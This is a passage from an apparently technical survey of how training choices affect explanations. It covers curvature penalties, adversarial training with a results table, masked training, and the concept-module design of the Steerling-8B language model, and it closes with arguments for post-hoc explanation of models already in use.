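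Engineers can also keep ReLU and add a penalty on curvature to the training loss. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) supports this approach by proving that gradient-based attributions are stable if the model meets certain smoothness conditions. However, limiting how far the scores move does not always preserve their order. When SmoothGrad's map of the maximum changes from (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53), each score moves by only 0.06, but the top feature switches and the rank correlation between the two maps is −1.

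Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, object that most existing defences limit a distance between maps, while researchers usually judge the result by top-k overlap. They instead define an explanation's "thickness", which measures how stable the ranking of its top $k$ features is, and train the model to increase it. That seems the better target when users read only the top of the list. But if a model depends almost equally on two features, forcing a clear gap between their scores requires changing what the model relies on.

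### Adversarial training

At each step of adversarial training, a search looks for the small perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the model then learns from the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

The objective concerns only predictions, so any improvement in the explanations is a side effect. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured this on three image datasets. They also tested a variant that blurs the feature maps after the network's first block. The table gives their results for plain gradients. Output-side instability is the relative change in the map compared with the change in the model's logits, and ROAD is the removal test that fills each missing pixel from its neighbours.

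| Data | Training | Accuracy | Output-side instability (lower is better) | ROAD score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 2.55 | 0.23 |
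| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 2.77 | 0.19 |

When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise that left the label unchanged, the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary networks, and blurring reduced the change further. But output-side stability, measured by dividing the change in the map by the change in the logits, got worse. This may be partly because adversarial training makes the logits change less, so the same change in the map gives a larger ratio.

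Adversarial training left the faithfulness of plain gradients unchanged or improved it slightly. For integrated gradients, it raised the ROAD score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on Imagenette, but the score fell from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST. These results are weaker evidence than a comparison of two methods on one network, because the networks may also differ in how much missing pixels affect them.

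Training lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on two datasets and by 25 on the third, Imagenette, so Tan and Tian's stable explanations avoid a loss of accuracy only when the model is already stable. The loss on Imagenette is probably not typical. The trained network still classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly, which suggests that the training recipe was poorly suited to this dataset.

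Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 with maps from ordinary networks, 3.08 with maps from adversarially trained ones and 3.14 when the network also blurred its feature maps. These ratings are evidence that the maps are more plausible. They are also slightly worrying, because the students, who had not been told which network produced which map, placed more trust in the less accurate networks.

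### Why robust models have clearer maps

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the clearer maps by comparing two quantities. One is robustness, the distance from an image to the nearest input that the model labels differently. The other is alignment, which measures how closely the gradient points in the same direction as the image itself:

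$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x^\top\nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

For a linear two-class model $f(x)=w^\top x$, whose boundary is where $f$ is zero, an input's distance to the boundary equals the length of its projection onto the gradient $w$. The input (3, 4) has length 5. If $w$ points in the same direction, the boundary is 5 away and the gradient looks like the input. If $w=(1,0)$, the boundary is only 3 away and the gradient looks less like the input. A robust linear model must therefore have gradients that look like its inputs.

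Deep networks follow this rule only loosely. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with different penalties on the gradient of the loss, then measured their alignment and robustness. The median alignment rose with the median robustness on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. On an MNIST digit, the black background adds nothing to the product $x^\top\nabla f(x)$, even if the absence of a stroke there affects the network's output. A map that looks more like the image also isn't necessarily more informative about the model. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that some saliency maps were little more than edge detectors because the maps resembled the input. Shah and colleagues' two-block images are better evidence for adversarial training, because the relevant block was known in advance and only the robust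 networks' gradients singled it out.

Constraining a network's saliency maps can also make it more robust to attacks. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) trained networks to have small gradients that matched the saliency maps of an adversarially trained network. These networks became more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and matching SmoothGrad versions of the maps helped more. Small gradients alone explain part of the gain, but the method improved robustness more than a penalty that only shrinks gradients. Noack and colleagues say it is not a practical defence because it needs a robust network to copy from.

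Results for text are similar. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) combined robustness training with explanation-guided training, and faithfulness improved on the measures it used. The paper tested only classifiers, and it describes the link between robustness and faithfulness as empirical, without a theory to explain it.

### Training with missing inputs

Making a model smoother does not ensure that it responds sensibly when someone blanks out part of its input. Engineers can prepare it for this by hiding random parts of the input during training, so that it learns to predict from what remains. This satisfies validity, the condition that training covered inputs like the altered ones, such as a sentence with a word deleted. Madsen and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning in 2024 and extended it to pretraining in 2026.

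Masked training makes the results of a deletion test more meaningful, but the effects of removing features separately still may not sum to the effect of removing them together. If two features are always equal in the data, like the cow and the grass in the earlier example, a model trained with masks learns to answer from either one alone. As with $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$, no pair of scores then predicts the effect of every removal.

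Masking can also change what the model relies on. Ordinary training might have produced the model $2x_1$, which does not use the grass. Masked training rewards a model for using the grass whenever the cow is hidden, so the model may learn a shortcut it would not have learned otherwise.

### Steerling-8B

In August 2026, Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model it had trained with explanations in mind throughout. Guide Labs sells this approach, so it has an interest in the conclusion that explaining ordinary models after training doesn't work.

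Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Instead of always predicting the next word, it learns to fill in masked words, which gives it a trained representation of a missing word. It also has a concept module just before its output layer. At each position, the network computes a vector $h$, and the module splits it into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon .$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for known concepts, such as "election" or "sarcasm", $\hat u$ is the same for concepts that the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so each concept contributes a definite amount to each word's logit. If a concept has an activation of 0.8 and its vector adds 2.5 to a word's logit at full strength, it contributes 2.0, and switching it off while holding the other parts fixed lowers the logit by exactly that amount.

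This exactness is easy to achieve, because any vector equals two other vectors plus a remainder. If most of the prediction passed through the remainder $\varepsilon$, the decomposition would explain very little, even though it would still be exact. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and train against it, for example by randomly dropping the remainder so that the model learns to predict without it. They report that larger training budgets shifted more of the prediction from the remainder to the concepts.

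The labels can also be incomplete. In an example from the paper, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The score would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but a person reading the label would misunderstand the reason for it.

A separate system, Atlas, supplied the labels. A language model tagged 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents, and Atlas merged about 500 million tags into more than 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs then trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of training data.

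The concept module reportedly adds little to the model's size or training compute. It accounts for 4% of the parameters, and Guide Labs expects that share to fall below 1% in the largest models. In training runs that spanned three orders of magnitude of compute, models with the module needed slightly more compute than models without it, but the difference did not grow with scale. These figures exclude the work of annotating the data.

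On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concept module from the effect of less training. The runs with and without the module compare models at equal compute, so they are better evidence that interpretability reduces performance only slightly.

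Steerling-8B's explanations of its input have weaker support than its concept scores. They use integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline, which follows a path from the mask to the actual word. In training a word is either masked or present, so the model saw the two ends of this path but not the blends in between, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as one of states the model was trained on. Integrated gradients can also be wrong about the effect of removing a single word, even when the baseline is right. Replacing the word with the mask and running the model would avoid both problems.

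Steerling-8B looks up training passages that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they are claiming similarity, not causation, since they don't estimate what the model would have done without those passages. They consider the Hessian calculation intractable at their scale, although Grosse and colleagues had approximated it for models more than six times as large.

Even the claim of similarity needs qualification. Madsen and colleagues argue that such a search is meaningful if it uses the same representation the model uses to predict. But the index contains embeddings from a different model, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's internal vectors to match them. A high-ranking passage may therefore be closer to the output in the other model's representation than in Steerling-8B's.

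### Models that already exist

Defenders of post-hoc methods can answer that most deployed models were not trained this way. An auditor examining a bank's credit model, or a hospital that has bought a scan classifier, can't replace the model with one that has a concept module. Explaining the replacement also would not explain the decisions the original model has already made. The same objection applies to Rudin's advice to use models simple enough to read.

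They can also answer that a post-hoc explanation can be right about a particular question without a general guarantee. Madsen and colleagues concede that each post-hoc method "can in principle succeed", but object that ordinary training doesn't ensure it. A user can often check the explanation, though. A lender can correct one entry in an applicant's record and run the model again to see whether the decision changes, and both versions of the record may be ordinary inputs. MAGIC's predictions for a single training run with a fixed seed show that questions about training data can have correct answers too. But the user can't assume that an answer checked for one change also holds for a larger change or for a retrained model.
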